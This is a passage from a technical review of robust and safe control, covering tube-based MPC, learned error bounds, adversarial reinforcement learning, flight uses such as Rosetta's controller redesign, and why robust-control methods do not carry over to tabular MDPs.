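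A simpler method uses only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast two trajectories can move apart when no feedback corrects them. Here the constant is 1.8 per step, and the disturbance adds at most 0.15 at each step. The tube size is 0.15, 0.42 and 0.91 after the first three steps and about 67 after ten, so it exceeds the tilt limit of 0.785 radians by the third step. According to Köhler and colleagues, a ten-step plan would be possible only if the disturbances were 99% smaller.

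A more elaborate method re-optimises the tube's shape and the feedback with every plan. For the quadrotor, this adds 55 state variables and 30 inputs to the planning problem. An earlier study measured 81.6 milliseconds per solver iteration with this method, compared with 159 microseconds for ordinary MPC, so the tube made each iteration about 500 times slower. The scheme with the precomputed tube adds no variables in this case and handles gusts of the same size. Köhler and colleagues infer from the size of the problem that its computing time should match that of ordinary MPC. They also warn that a precomputed tube can be more conservative on other plants.

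The guarantees require more computation when the model error depends on the plan. In another test, two parameters of the pitch and roll dynamics were wrong by up to 10%, and there were no gusts. The controller now needed a horizon of 4.5 seconds to find a safe plan, and planning took about 4.5 times as long as with ordinary MPC. A cruder error bound reduced the computing time by 32% but was more conservative.

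The controller also kept peak tilt angles and commands 30 to 70% lower than in the test with gusts, because large commands would have widened the tube. To use a constant error bound instead, the designers would have had to reduce either the largest allowed angles and commands or the parameter error by 85%.

The simulations illustrate the computing cost well, but they test a slightly different controller from the one in the theorem. The program checks the limits only at the sampling times. In the test with wrong parameters, it also predicts the tube as if the state and input were constant between samples. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation.

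### Solve times for nonlinear plants

Lishkova and Cannon (2023), in *A successive convexification approach for robust receding horizon control*, solve a series of convex problems at each time step instead of a general nonlinear one. In each round, their controller linearises the model around a trial trajectory, plans a tube that contains the linearisation error, and uses the result as the next trial trajectory. The model must be a difference of convex functions, which makes each problem convex. The controller can stop after any number of rounds and still have a valid plan.

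The published solve times are for the version without disturbances. On a plant with two states, three rounds took 0.29 seconds at the first step and 0.12 seconds at the second, while a general nonlinear solver took about 1.55 seconds at each. Over the whole run, the cost was 3.6% higher than with the general solver. On a plant with four states, the second step took 0.45 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for the general solver, and the costs were equal.

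Neither method was fast enough to run in real time. The simulated two-state plant advances in steps of 0.008 seconds, and even the faster controller would have needed a computer about 15 times as fast to keep up. The programs were written in Python, so a compiled implementation would probably narrow the gap.

Lishkova and Cannon also ran the robust version on both plants. In the first, disturbances were at most 0.02, in an equation where the input could reach 150. One state reached −19.98, close to its limit of −20, so the tube left almost no unused room, but the disturbances were also very small. For the second plant, the disturbance bound was 0.0001. They also shortened the horizon from 25 steps to 10, doubled the state limits, and raised the input limit from 33 to 250. With so many changes, comparing the two versions cannot show what was lost by adding robustness.

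### Letting reinforcement learning tune the controller

All of these tests assume that the designer knows the disturbance bound. A designer who doesn't know it has to get it from data, and reinforcement learning is one way to choose it. Reiter and colleagues classify combinations of MPC and reinforcement learning by the role of MPC, which can be an expert that a policy learns from, part of the policy, or a source of estimates of a state's value.

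A 2019 scheme used robust MPC as the policy and Q-learning to adjust its settings, including the disturbance set W, the feedback gain and the cost function. Each update had to keep W large enough to contain every disturbance observed so far. Because W is convex, the controller had to store only the corners of the smallest convex set containing those disturbances.

In one simulation, the true disturbances filled an octagon, but the controller's disturbance set W could have only four sides. A four-sided set cannot fit an octagon closely everywhere, so the learner fitted it closely where doing so lowered the cost. When the target moved to the edge of the allowed positions, the set changed shape on that side, and the safety margin there shrank by about 0.019 on a limit of 1.

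The other simulation was of an industrial evaporator. After 10,000 samples, the learned set was larger than the initial one, but the plant could operate closer to its cheapest steady state. So the smallest set that fits the data is not always the best one for the task.

The safety proof relies on the strong assumption that future disturbances stay within the range of past ones. Suppose the cart's designer uses the largest disturbance in the first n steps as the bound. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the largest of the first 2n is equally likely to occur in either half. The learned bound therefore fails within the next n steps with probability 1/2, however large n is. More data makes the failures smaller and rarer per step, but only a safety margin or knowledge of the physics can rule them out.

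When a disturbance falls outside the learned set, the scheme enlarges the set. If no plan satisfies the limits on the state, the scheme replaces those limits with penalties and loses the guarantee. The published simulations had no such feasibility problems, so the method can run without them on these two plants, but this doesn't show that the learned sets were large enough.

### Confidence intervals and a way back

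A statistical model can also supply the error bound. A Gaussian process, for example, predicts the next state from the current state and input, and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which grows with distance from the data. A controller can build a tube from the confidence intervals around these predictions and require each plan to end in a safe set where a known backup controller works. If it later finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup, as in the proof with the shifted plan.

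An early design of this kind, also from 2019, first explored the dynamics of a simulated inverted pendulum. It learned most when its safe plans were four steps long. With one-step plans, it could never go more than one step from the safe set. With five-step plans, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was at first too large to allow much exploration.

The designers then tested it on a cart that balances a pole while moving towards a goal 0.4 metres from the end of its rail. The controller planned a short path back to the safe set and, separately, a longer trajectory to reduce the cost. They compared it with a controller that used the same kind of statistical model but planned no path back. Both controllers learned over eight episodes, and the designers repeated each experiment six times.

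| Steps in the longer plan | Failed runs, no way back | Cost, no way back | Failed runs, with way back | Cost, with way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With the longest plan, the safe controller's cost was only 7% higher than the other controller's. With shorter plans, the safe controller mostly failed to do the task well. The costs are averages over successful runs in the last episode, so the other controller's figures exclude its crashes.

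The difference in failures is large enough to show that the way back matters. The zero failure counts are weaker evidence of safety in absolute terms. Each comes from 48 runs, and even if those runs were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with it at the 95% confidence level.

The experiment also departed from the theorem. The designers widened the confidence intervals by a fixed factor of 2 instead of the theoretical factor, which can be very conservative. They also calculated the backup controller from the true dynamics, which a real learner would not know. The test therefore shows what the method can do when it starts with a safe backup controller, not how to find one.

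### Tubes from neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, which is one reason to try neural networks. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, train five small networks on the same plant. Each network predicts the next state and its uncertainty. A reinforcement learning agent proposes an action. The controller then looks for the closest action from which all five tubes stay within the limits and end in a terminal set, so the agent has less freedom where the networks' predictions differ.

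The method starts from 8,000 samples collected by a simple, safe controller, which takes less than three minutes at 50 measurements per second. Gronauer and colleagues tested it in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link robot arm and a drone with twelve states, and averaged each result over five random seeds.

Without any prior model, the method still broke the limits sometimes, but far less often than most of the five other safe learning methods in the comparison. One of the five did about as well on the drone. The method's final reward was slightly lower than the best competitor's.

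Gronauer and colleagues then gave the networks a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20%, so the networks only had to learn the remaining error. Violations fell by roughly a factor of ten, disappearing on the pendulum and almost disappearing on the drone. The reward did not fall, and on the pendulum it rose substantially. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this suggests that inaccurate predictions caused most of the earlier violations.

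The cart with the pole remained difficult. It starts at an unstable balance point, so as the terminal set grows, the cart soon reaches states where the controller cannot yet stabilise it. The controller can visit these states safely only with accurate networks, which require training data from the same states.

A tube proof requires an error bound that holds for every disturbance and a terminal set that is robustly invariant. Here the networks only estimate the error, and five networks trained on similar data can all be wrong in the same way. The terminal set is the convex hull of earlier states from which the solver found a plan. Nothing ensures that a controller can stay inside that hull, particularly at points between those states.

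The solver's failures point to the same weakness. In most experiments it failed to find a valid plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case on the robot arm it failed in about 39%. When the solver fails, the controller first falls back on its old plan. If the solver keeps failing for a whole horizon, the limits become penalties and the guarantee no longer holds, even in theory.

Gronauer and colleagues also tested 54 combinations of settings on the pendulum, with five trials each. Larger ensembles caused fewer violations, and so did a terminal set that grew more slowly, though with lower rewards. Longer plans made learning faster but caused more violations. Planning further ahead should do no harm with an exact model, so this result is consistent with prediction errors accumulating along the plan.

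### Exploring in a single run

Most learning experiments return the plant to a starting position after each episode, which is often impossible on a real machine. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for learning in one continuous run. With a probability the designer chooses, the controller stays within all limits at all times, stops exploring after a finite number of model updates, and ends up with a nearly optimal policy over its planning horizon.

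The controller keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data. It looks for a plan that is safe and returns to a known safe set under every model. Under at least one model, the plan must also pass through a state where the models are still uncertain. If the plant reaches that state, the controller learns from the measurement there. If the plant instead ends up far from the planned path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the controller learns from that part of the run.

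Suppose the cart's motor strength b is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the disturbance is at most 0.1. The cart is 0.3 from the mark, and the track ends at 1. An outward input is safe for every b only if it is at most 0.4, because 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. If the controller applies 0.4 and the cart moves by 0.4, b must be between 0.75 and 1.25. From the same position, an input of 0.48 would now be safe. The remaining uncertainty about b comes from the disturbance. The theorem likewise gives a lower limit, proportional to the noise bound, on the achievable accuracy.

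The guarantee requires the designer to know bounds on the noise and on the complexity of the unknown dynamics. The plant must start in a set where a known controller is safe under every model not yet ruled out, and within that set the controller must be able to steer the plant from any state to any other. The result about near-optimal reward also requires the model to be accurate there already. If errors can grow from step to step, the bound on exploration time grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

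Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone following a heart-shaped path in a steady wind and a car on an oval track. They measured regret, the accumulated distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have been. In both tasks, their controller's regret was about a tenth that of a controller that never learned, and about a tenth that of one that explored first and pursued the task later. Computing a plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on a laptop, about half the 60-millisecond time step.

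Neither the drone nor the car violated a limit in these experiments, but the experiments did not use the full method from the theorem. Prajapat and colleagues used fifteen sampled models in place of the infinite set of possible ones. The theory then requires tighter limits to cover the models in between, but they left this tightening out and chose the number of samples so that the limits held in practice. They also planned fixed inputs instead of feedback rules. With ten runs per task, the result is still compatible with a violation probability as high as 26% per run. The runs support the claims about learning speed and computing time much better than the claim about safety.

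### On a real robot

These learning experiments were all simulated, so the programmer decided which disturbances occurred. Gronauer and colleagues name computing speed as an obstacle to using their method on a real robot. Real hardware also has delays, worn parts and imperfect position estimates, which the simulated plants mostly lack.

In *Robust constrained learning-based NMPC enabling reliable mobile robot path tracking*, Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot (2016) tested a related method outdoors. Their controller used a Gaussian process to learn the model error of a 900-kilogram robot and kept the robot within a set distance of its path. The tests covered more than 5 kilometres at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The robot drove cautiously in the first trials and faster as the uncertainty shrank.

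The test shows that such a controller can drive a heavy vehicle over rough ground in real time using an on-board camera system, but it cannot establish whether the confidence intervals would have been right on ground the robot had not yet crossed. The robot also drove the same paths repeatedly, which suits a model that is accurate only near its data.

### Training against an adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005), by Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, brought H-infinity control into reinforcement learning by turning the game between controller and disturbance into a learning problem. One agent learns to control the plant while another learns to disturb it, and the disturbing agent is penalized according to the size of its disturbance. The score corresponds to the total of x² + u² − γ²w² in the cart's game, but the agents improve through experience instead of solving a Riccati equation.

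Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear, the learned policy and value function matched the solution from H-infinity theory. On the full swing-up task, the learned controller still worked after changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail. The swing-up result has no theorem to compare with, and it shows robustness only to the changes they tried.

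Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to control simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots while an adversary, also a neural network, learned to push the robots off balance. The resulting policies performed better than those from a standard method when conditions differed from those in training. In these tasks, they also performed better without disturbances, although making a controller robust usually worsens its performance in that case.

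What is lost is the proof. For γ = 2, the cart's Riccati equation gives P = 1.758, and under the rule u = −0.758x the inequality

x² + u² − γ²w² + P(x + u + w)² ≤ Px²

holds for every x and every w. Adding it up over time proves that the gain is at most 2. Suppose a learner's estimate of P is 5% too low, at 1.67, and its rule is u = −0.67x. The worst w then makes the left side 1.76x², which is more than 1.67x², so the learned value function proves nothing. The rule itself is fine, since its gain is 1.80.

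An engineer can confirm this for a linear plant with the eigenvalue test. There is no comparably simple test for a walking robot controlled by a neural network, so the only evidence is the adversary's failure to find a worse disturbance, which can be misleading. For example, an adversary that had learned only to alternate the direction of its pushes would produce a gain of 0.85 against the cart's LQR controller, less than half of the true 1.90.

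Training can also fail. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear plants with quadratic costs, where the right answer is known. They found that the usual method of updating the two agents in turn can make the plant unstable if the initial controller is not robust enough against the adversary.

The cart shows why the initial controller matters. Under u = −0.5x, the gain for a constant push is about 2.24. If γ = 2, which is below this gain, an adversary facing this controller can raise the score without limit by pushing steadily, so it has no best strategy to learn. Rules of the form u = −kx avoid this problem only if k is between about 0.58 and 1.21. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the initial controller is robust enough, a modified method reaches the optimum and keeps the plant stable throughout. Their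 method lets the adversary finish learning before each update of the controller.

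## Use in aircraft, spacecraft and industry

A controller in an aircraft or a refinery is subject to model errors that its designers may not have considered. Its performance is hard to interpret, though, because there is seldom an identical plant with a different controller to compare it with.

### Rosetta's weak thruster

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the Rosetta probe in March 2004 to meet a comet ten years later. An attitude controller had to keep the probe pointing in the right direction during long burns. Airbus had already used H-infinity methods for this controller in 2004, according to *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites* (Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues, 2015), so the case does not compare H-infinity control with a different method.

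In September 2010 a test revealed a leak in the propulsion system. ESA (2010) decided not to re-pressurise the system and instead to run the thrusters at falling pressure, which made their behaviour less certain. The first large burns towards the comet began on 17 January 2011. The next day, the second burn stopped after changing the probe's speed by about 30 of the planned 274 metres per second. In an explanation transcribed by Lakdawalla (2011) in *Rosetta Update*, the spacecraft's operations manager, Andrea Accomazzo, said the probe had tilted about two degrees from its commanded attitude, so its fault detection interrupted the burn and switched to a safe mode, in which the probe turns towards Earth and waits. ESA's mission status report *No. 150* (2011) names thruster 9A as the suspected cause.

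The safe mode had switched the probe to its spare set of thrusters, and the operators then changed how the thrusters fired. After a test burn on 21 January, they completed three more burns in three days and reached about 98% of the planned speed change. This was more than three years before Airbus replaced the attitude controllers. A small correction burn failed on 10 February because the operators had forgotten to send a command, according to ESA's *No. 151* (2011). The burn succeeded a week later with the original thrusters, and ESA's *No. 152* (2011) concludes that these thrusters had no permanent fault. It also traces some odd behaviour during the February safe mode to a poorly chosen filter setting in the attitude controller.

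Falcoz and colleagues give thruster 9's loss of efficiency as 7.4%. For the redesign, they assumed that each thruster delivered 7 newtons instead of its original 10, so the loss was about half a newton. But thruster 9 sits more than a metre off the probe's centre line, so this loss produces a torque of about 0.6 newton-metres around the Y axis. The long solar panels lie along this axis, so the probe turns around it fairly easily.

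The Rosetta spacecraft hibernated from June 2011 to January 2014. In March 2014, Airbus designed new controllers for it with hinfstruct, software based on Apkarian and Noll's method for structured H-infinity control. The controller for each of the three axes consisted of five second-order filters in parallel. The engineers built a family of plant models with different thruster strengths and other uncertain properties. They designed a controller for some of these models, tested it on the whole family, added the worst cases to the design problem and repeated the process until the controller met the specification. In the final check, the loop gain on each axis could double before the loop became unstable, even for the worst model in the family.

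This procedure covers only a finite list of models, unlike the small-gain theorem. The margins give some protection against plants not on the list, but the engineers gave up part of the formal guarantee to use a method closer to their usual practice.

Falcoz and colleagues then ran the flight software with a simulated spacecraft and weakened thruster 9 by 7.4% for 400 seconds. The pointing error around the Y axis reached 3.4 degrees with the old controller, enough to trigger the fault detection again, but stayed below 0.8 degrees with the new one. Around the X axis the improvement was small, from 1.4 to 1.2 degrees. They attribute the improvement to a higher control gain. A higher gain also keeps the cart closer to the mark under a constant push.

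ESA uploaded the new controllers to Rosetta in May 2014 and tested them in a 40-minute manoeuvre. The first big braking burn followed on 21 May. ESA planned it to last just under eight hours and slow the probe by 291 metres per second relative to the comet (ESA, 2014). Rosetta reached the comet in August, and its lander touched down on 12 November.

Falcoz and colleagues also compared flight data from two equivalent manoeuvres, one flown with each controller. Pointing errors were clearly smaller with the new controller, especially around the Y axis. This is unusually good evidence for a space mission, although the thrusters may not have behaved identically in both manoeuvres.

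In *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission*, Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz make the much larger claim that Airbus and the French space agency CNES could not design suitable controllers with their own software, and that the mission would have failed without hinfstruct. Falcoz worked on the redesign, so the account is well informed, but Apkarian and Noll invented the method behind hinfstruct and so have an interest in crediting it. The operators also completed the burns of January 2011 with the old controllers, which counts against the claim.

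The test with the flight software supports only the conclusion that, if thruster 9 had weakened again, the old controller would probably have let the probe tilt far enough to interrupt the burn. After the burn of 21 May, ESA reported that the thrusters had performed very well. If the fault did not return, the burn did not test the new controller against it. When the fault occurred in 2011, the fault detection, the spare thrusters and the operators protected the mission.

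### A Harrier with an H-infinity controller

The Harrier jet can hover on engine thrust and also fly on its wings, so no single linear model describes it well. Engineers usually control such a plane by gain scheduling, changing the controller's settings with the flight condition. According to the book *Flight Control Systems*, earlier optimal controllers for several inputs and outputs had high order, and it was unclear how to schedule them. British researchers first designed a controller for a generic computer model of a vertical take-off aircraft. Its success led to two years of funding for a Cambridge University team to prepare a controller for a real Harrier.

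*Taking H∞ control into flight* (Hyde and Glover, 1993) describes a controller for the longitudinal motion of a vertical/short take-off and landing (VSTOL) aircraft, including its pitch, height and forward speed. Hyde and Glover first used weights to give the plant a suitable frequency response, then designed an H-infinity controller to make the loop robust. They also had to account for gain scheduling and actuator limits, and pilots tested the controller in a simulator. *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law* (Hyde, Glover and Shanks, 1995) reports that the controller then flew successfully on a research Harrier, on its first flight and on later ones.

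The flights are most informative about the parts of the controller that the linear theorem does not cover. Apkarian and Noll note that a scheduled controller can stabilise a plant at every fixed condition but fail to do so while conditions change. The Harrier's controller worked under the changes in the tests, but how much more model error the loop could have tolerated cannot be inferred from trouble-free flights. Hyde and colleagues describe shorter design times and better robustness only as potential benefits.

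### Satellites and launchers

Before 2010, Airbus used H-infinity control for several space projects, including a laser link in 1998 and the Mars Express probe in 2003, but the method did not become routine. Falcoz and colleagues explain that the controllers were too large for the on-board software, simplifying them tended to spoil their performance, only specialists could choose the weights well, and the work took too long when a project needed results quickly.

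Tests on a Eurostar telecommunications satellite illustrate the problem with simplifying a controller. The satellite's solar panels bend, and its software needed a controller of order 8, meaning one with eight internal states. A standard design based on the structured singular value μ had order 75. Engineers reduced it to order 8 and, for comparison, designed another controller directly at that order. They checked all of these controllers against more than 1,000 plant models.

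| | Order 75 | Reduced to order 8 | Designed at order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain increase tolerated (required: factor of 2) | 1.84 | 1.40 | 2.01 |
| Loop gain at fast vibrations (required: below 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Settling time in seconds | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.3 |

The reduction removed much of the controller's margin but hardly changed the settling time, and the satellite still pointed well in Airbus's detailed simulator. Engineers who looked only at normal operation would not have noticed the loss. For the same reason, years of trouble-free flight are weak evidence about a controller's margins.

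Airbus then made hinfstruct part of its design process and used it for three Eurostar satellites and the BepiColombo probe. An older in-house program still adjusts the result to satisfy nonlinear requirements, so the final controller may not be the one that minimised the H-infinity norm. *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle* (Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues, 2017) lists the French satellite Microscope and some piloted flight tests as further uses of structured H-infinity control in flight.

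Launchers are a natural application because a rocket is unstable, bends in flight and carries sloshing fuel. Navarro-Tapia and colleagues expect the method to reduce the tuning needed before each mission of Vega, a European launcher. *Structured Control for Future European Launchers* (Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier, 2017), a study involving the manufacturer ArianeGroup and CNES, examines the method for later rockets. Researchers are still developing such designs, for example in *Thrust Vector Control for Flexible Launch Vehicles* (Marques dos Santos de Carvalho Diz, Theodoulis and Simplício, 2026). These are design studies, so they do not add to the evidence from flights.

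### How practitioners rate the methods

In March 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the 77 members of its Industry Committee how much impact various methods had had in practice. Of these, 66 replied (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *Industry engagement with control research*). The shares of low ratings come from IFAC (2019).

| | High impact so far | Low or no impact so far | High impact expected |
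|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| MPC | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |

MPC's ratings were similar in every sector, but robust control's varied. Of the 14 respondents with experience in aerospace, 36% rated the impact of robust control as high, compared with 9% of the 34 from the process industries and 10% of the 10 from the car industry. These groups are small, and the aerospace figure represents five people and the car industry figure one.

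The respondents were also not a random sample of engineers. Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, lists 36 members from industry and 37 from universities, many of them nominated by IFAC's own bodies. Their answers partly reflect what they had heard about. MPC was running in thousands of plants, yet 11% rated its impact as low or nonexistent. Samad and colleagues take such answers as a sign that control specialists know little about applications outside their own fields, and add that companies often keep successful uses confidential. Companies have at least as much reason to keep failures confidential, so published cases cannot provide a failure rate for either method.

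### Is industrial MPC robust MPC?

The IFAC survey's high rating for MPC may not apply to tube-based MPC, because the survey has one entry for MPC and does not distinguish between nominal and robust versions. Its entry for robust control also does not single out H-infinity methods. For the early history of MPC, Samad and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by Qin and Badgwell, which counted several thousand MPC applications based on five commercial products. Most were in refining, petrochemicals and chemicals.

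These figures don't show what share of installations use a robust formulation, but the way process companies work suggests that most rely on a nominal model and careful tuning. Engineers usually fit the model to plant data and tailor each controller to one site. According to Samad and colleagues, a single reactor's production can be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, so a company can afford an on-site engineer to adjust the controller when it performs badly.

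A tube controller would need a justifiable disturbance bound, which the engineer would have to revise whenever the plant changed. A generous bound also costs money if the most profitable operating point lies close to a limit. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, who include engineers from Honeywell and Saudi Aramco, write in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that many industries need easier-to-use MPC more than better algorithms. Practitioners want help with commissioning, monitoring and maintenance.

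Industrial MPC is also rarely the only controller in a plant. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes a common arrangement in which PID loops do the basic control and an advanced controller chooses their setpoints. If MPC fails to find a plan, the PID loops can keep using the last setpoints. A plant's good safety record may therefore be due as much to these loops, its operators and its emergency shutdown system as to MPC.

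Field tests in buildings measure the benefits of MPC more directly. Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues (2025), in *From theory to practice*, reviewed such tests and found average savings of 30% in heating and cooling energy and 25% in energy costs. The tests lasted 41 days on average, and most were in buildings with less than 10,000 square metres of floor area. The savings are large, but they measure efficiency, not whether a building stays within its temperature limits. A six-week test may also miss the coldest or hottest days of the year, when a building is most likely to go outside those limits.

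Engineers have more reason to want a proof when they cannot adjust each controller on site. A car maker may install the same controller in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and correcting it means a recall. But these products also have less computing power. Samad and colleagues note that embedded processors are often several generations behind desktop ones, partly because safety-critical hardware takes so long to certify. They cite certification and the testing it requires as one reason commercial aircraft still fly with gain-scheduled PID controllers, although aircraft manufacturers use advanced control methods extensively to design and verify those controllers.

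## Analysis: why the two constructions fail on a table of states

Rosetta's engineers could describe a weak thruster with one number, its thrust in newtons. Every robust controller discussed so far depends on such numbers, because the designer has to add them, subtract them and measure their size. The states of a finite MDP are only entries in a list, so these operations are not defined on them.

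### States without arithmetic

Suppose someone renames the states of an MDP. If σ(s) is the new name of state s, the renamed table has

p′(σ(s′) | σ(s), a) = p(s′ | s, a) and r′(σ(s), a) = r(s, a)

Substituting these into the Bellman equation gives V′(σ(s)) = V(s), so every state keeps its value and its best action. Renaming doesn't affect Q-learning either, because the algorithm uses a state's name only to look up its entries in the table.

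The H-infinity norm depends on the names given to the states. Under u = −x, a push of 1 moves the cart from the mark to the cell called 1, so the state is as large as the push. If the designer calls that cell 100 instead, the same push produces a state 100 times as large, although the cart has not changed. *Online Robust Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Limited Prediction* (2021) writes the H-infinity problem as minimising the worst ratio of total cost to the energy of the disturbance, Σ‖w‖². On a table, the rewards still supply the total cost, but the energy is not meaningful because w is a difference between two states, which depends on their names.

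The tube's feedback rule, u = v + K(x − z), has the same problem. If the states are rooms, "kitchen minus hallway" is undefined. The nominal model may not carry over either, since MPC typically plans with a deterministic model, according to Reiter and colleagues. If a robot is equally likely to end up in the kitchen or the garage, no room halfway between them can serve as the prediction.

The designer can still list the rooms where the robot might be after each step, but the list depends on the plan. For a linear plant, the error equation does not contain the plan, so the designer computes one set R and adds it to any plan. On a table, each fixed plan has its own sequence of sets, and four actions over ten steps give about a million fixed plans.

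A small table also makes the tube unnecessary, because exact dynamic programming on one takes little computation. With 25 states, four actions and ten steps, it evaluates only 1,000 combinations.

Renaming the states does not change the L1 distance between two probability distributions, because it sums |p(s′) − q(s′)| over all next states, whatever their names. A designer can therefore use it to measure model error on a table, but an error that looks small on a map may not be small in L1 distance.

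*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, recommends adapting robust control methods for agents whose environment changes after training. In its lava world, the bridge across a lake of lava shifts by one cell. If moves are deterministic, a move onto a cell that the bridge has left now ends in lava. The L1 distance between the old and new next-state distributions for that move is 2, the maximum, so a policy that tolerates only small errors in the transition probabilities is not protected against the shift.

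### Six numbers or 2,400

A linear model x⁺ = Ax + Bu with two states and one input has six unknown numbers, four in A and two in B. In general, a model with n states and p inputs has n(n + p) unknowns (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017, *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*), and each measurement supplies n values. So without noise, three measurements at sufficiently different states and inputs determine the whole two-state model. The model then applies at every state, including those the plant has never visited.

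A table with 25 states and four actions has 100 rows of probabilities. Each row has 25 entries that add up to 1, so 24 of them are free, which makes 2,400 unknown numbers. A transition from one row gives no information about the other 99, so learning what "right" does in one cell does not narrow down what it does in the next. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019) describes this as the case "without structural knowledge". In the earlier example of safe exploration, by contrast, one measurement of the cart narrowed down the motor's strength for the whole track.

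Q-learning has fewer unknowns, only 100 for this table, because it learns values instead of probabilities. But it also learns less from each time step. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that each step gives d equations for fitting a model of a plant with d state variables, but only one for learning values.

A linear structure makes exploration easier too. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that if a learner on an unknown linear plant adds random noise to its inputs, its regret (the total performance it loses relative to the optimal controller) grows roughly as √T over T steps, and that no strategy can achieve a slower rate. On a table, the time random exploration needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. In a corridor where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start, a learner that chooses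 at random makes 20 correct moves in a row in about one of a million attempts.

However, a plant with few unknowns can still be hard to control. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) describes classes of linear plants for which the number of samples needed to find a stabilising controller grows exponentially with the number of states. In its examples, the input reaches most states only indirectly. The paper left open whether this can also happen when noise excites every state, which makes a plant easier to identify.

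*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that two linear plants can be nearly identical and still have no single feedback gain that stabilises both. In each plant, the input enters at one end of a chain of states, and the state at the other end grows on its own. The plants differ only in a tiny direct effect of the input on the growing state.

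If the growing state triples at every step and each link of the chain halves the signal, a difference of 0.002 is enough with ten states. If the inputs are about as strong as the noise, any learner then needs at least about a million samples to find a stabilising gain with 95% confidence, and each additional state quadruples this number. The parameter count is therefore a good argument that small plants with direct control, such as the cart, are easier to learn than a table, but it does not establish this for every linear plant.

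### How many samples an error bound needs

A tabular learner can get an error bound by counting. If it has tried an action in a state n times, the observed frequencies p̂ are an estimate of the true row p. Weissman and colleagues proved a bound on the L1 error in 2003. *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms* (2018) restates it, and for m possible next states it implies

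P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2ᵐ − 2) · exp(−nε²/2)

The first factor is the number of groups of states, which is about 34 million for 25 states. The L1 error is twice the largest error in the probability of any group, so the proof bounds the error for each group and adds up the bounds.

For 25 states and 95% confidence, setting the right side to 0.05 gives ε = √(40.6/n), which is 0.64 after 100 samples. An L1 error of ε can put up to ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states, so the true probability of the worst state, such as a fall, may be about 0.32 higher than the estimate. Reducing this possible error to 0.01 takes about 100,000 samples for this one row and about ten million for all 100 rows. If all the bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, the total is about 12.5 million.

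*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Petrik, 2019) gives a pest-control example in which even a small model error can be expensive. The population ranges from 0 to 50, and there are five possible treatments. The policy that is optimal for the nominal model earns $8,820, but an L1 error of at most 0.05 in the transition probabilities can turn this into a loss of $6,725. By the same inequality, a learner would need about 31,000 samples per row to guarantee an error that small.

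Petrik also calls this kind of bound very conservative. In another of his examples, the true value of a state is 6.3, but after eleven samples the bound guarantees only 2.1. A Bayesian calculation gives 5.8, but it needs a prior distribution. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter inequalities without a prior. For large samples, though, the possible improvement is limited. If all 25 next states are equally likely, a normal approximation puts the 95th percentile of the L1 error at about 4.9/√n, so the learner would still need about 60,000 samples, compared with 100,000 before.

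Far fewer samples are needed if only one outcome matters. For a single event, such as a fall, there is one group of states instead of 34 million, and the corresponding inequality requires about 15,000 samples. If the event never occurs in the trials, a simpler argument applies. An event with a probability of at least 1% has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of not occurring in n trials, and this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 trials without the event therefore show, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below 1%.

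Counting can show that an action is fairly safe only after the learner has taken it hundreds of times, and each of these trials risks an accident. If the true probability of an accident is 1% per trial, the chance of at least one in 300 trials is 95%. Even if the probability is only 0.1%, the chance is 26%.

### What a learner has at the start

A learner facing an unknown linear plant starts without a nominal model, an error bound or a feedback rule, just as a tabular learner does. Zeng and colleagues note that many learning algorithms for linear plants assume an initial stabilising controller. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) calls this assumption "by no means practical".

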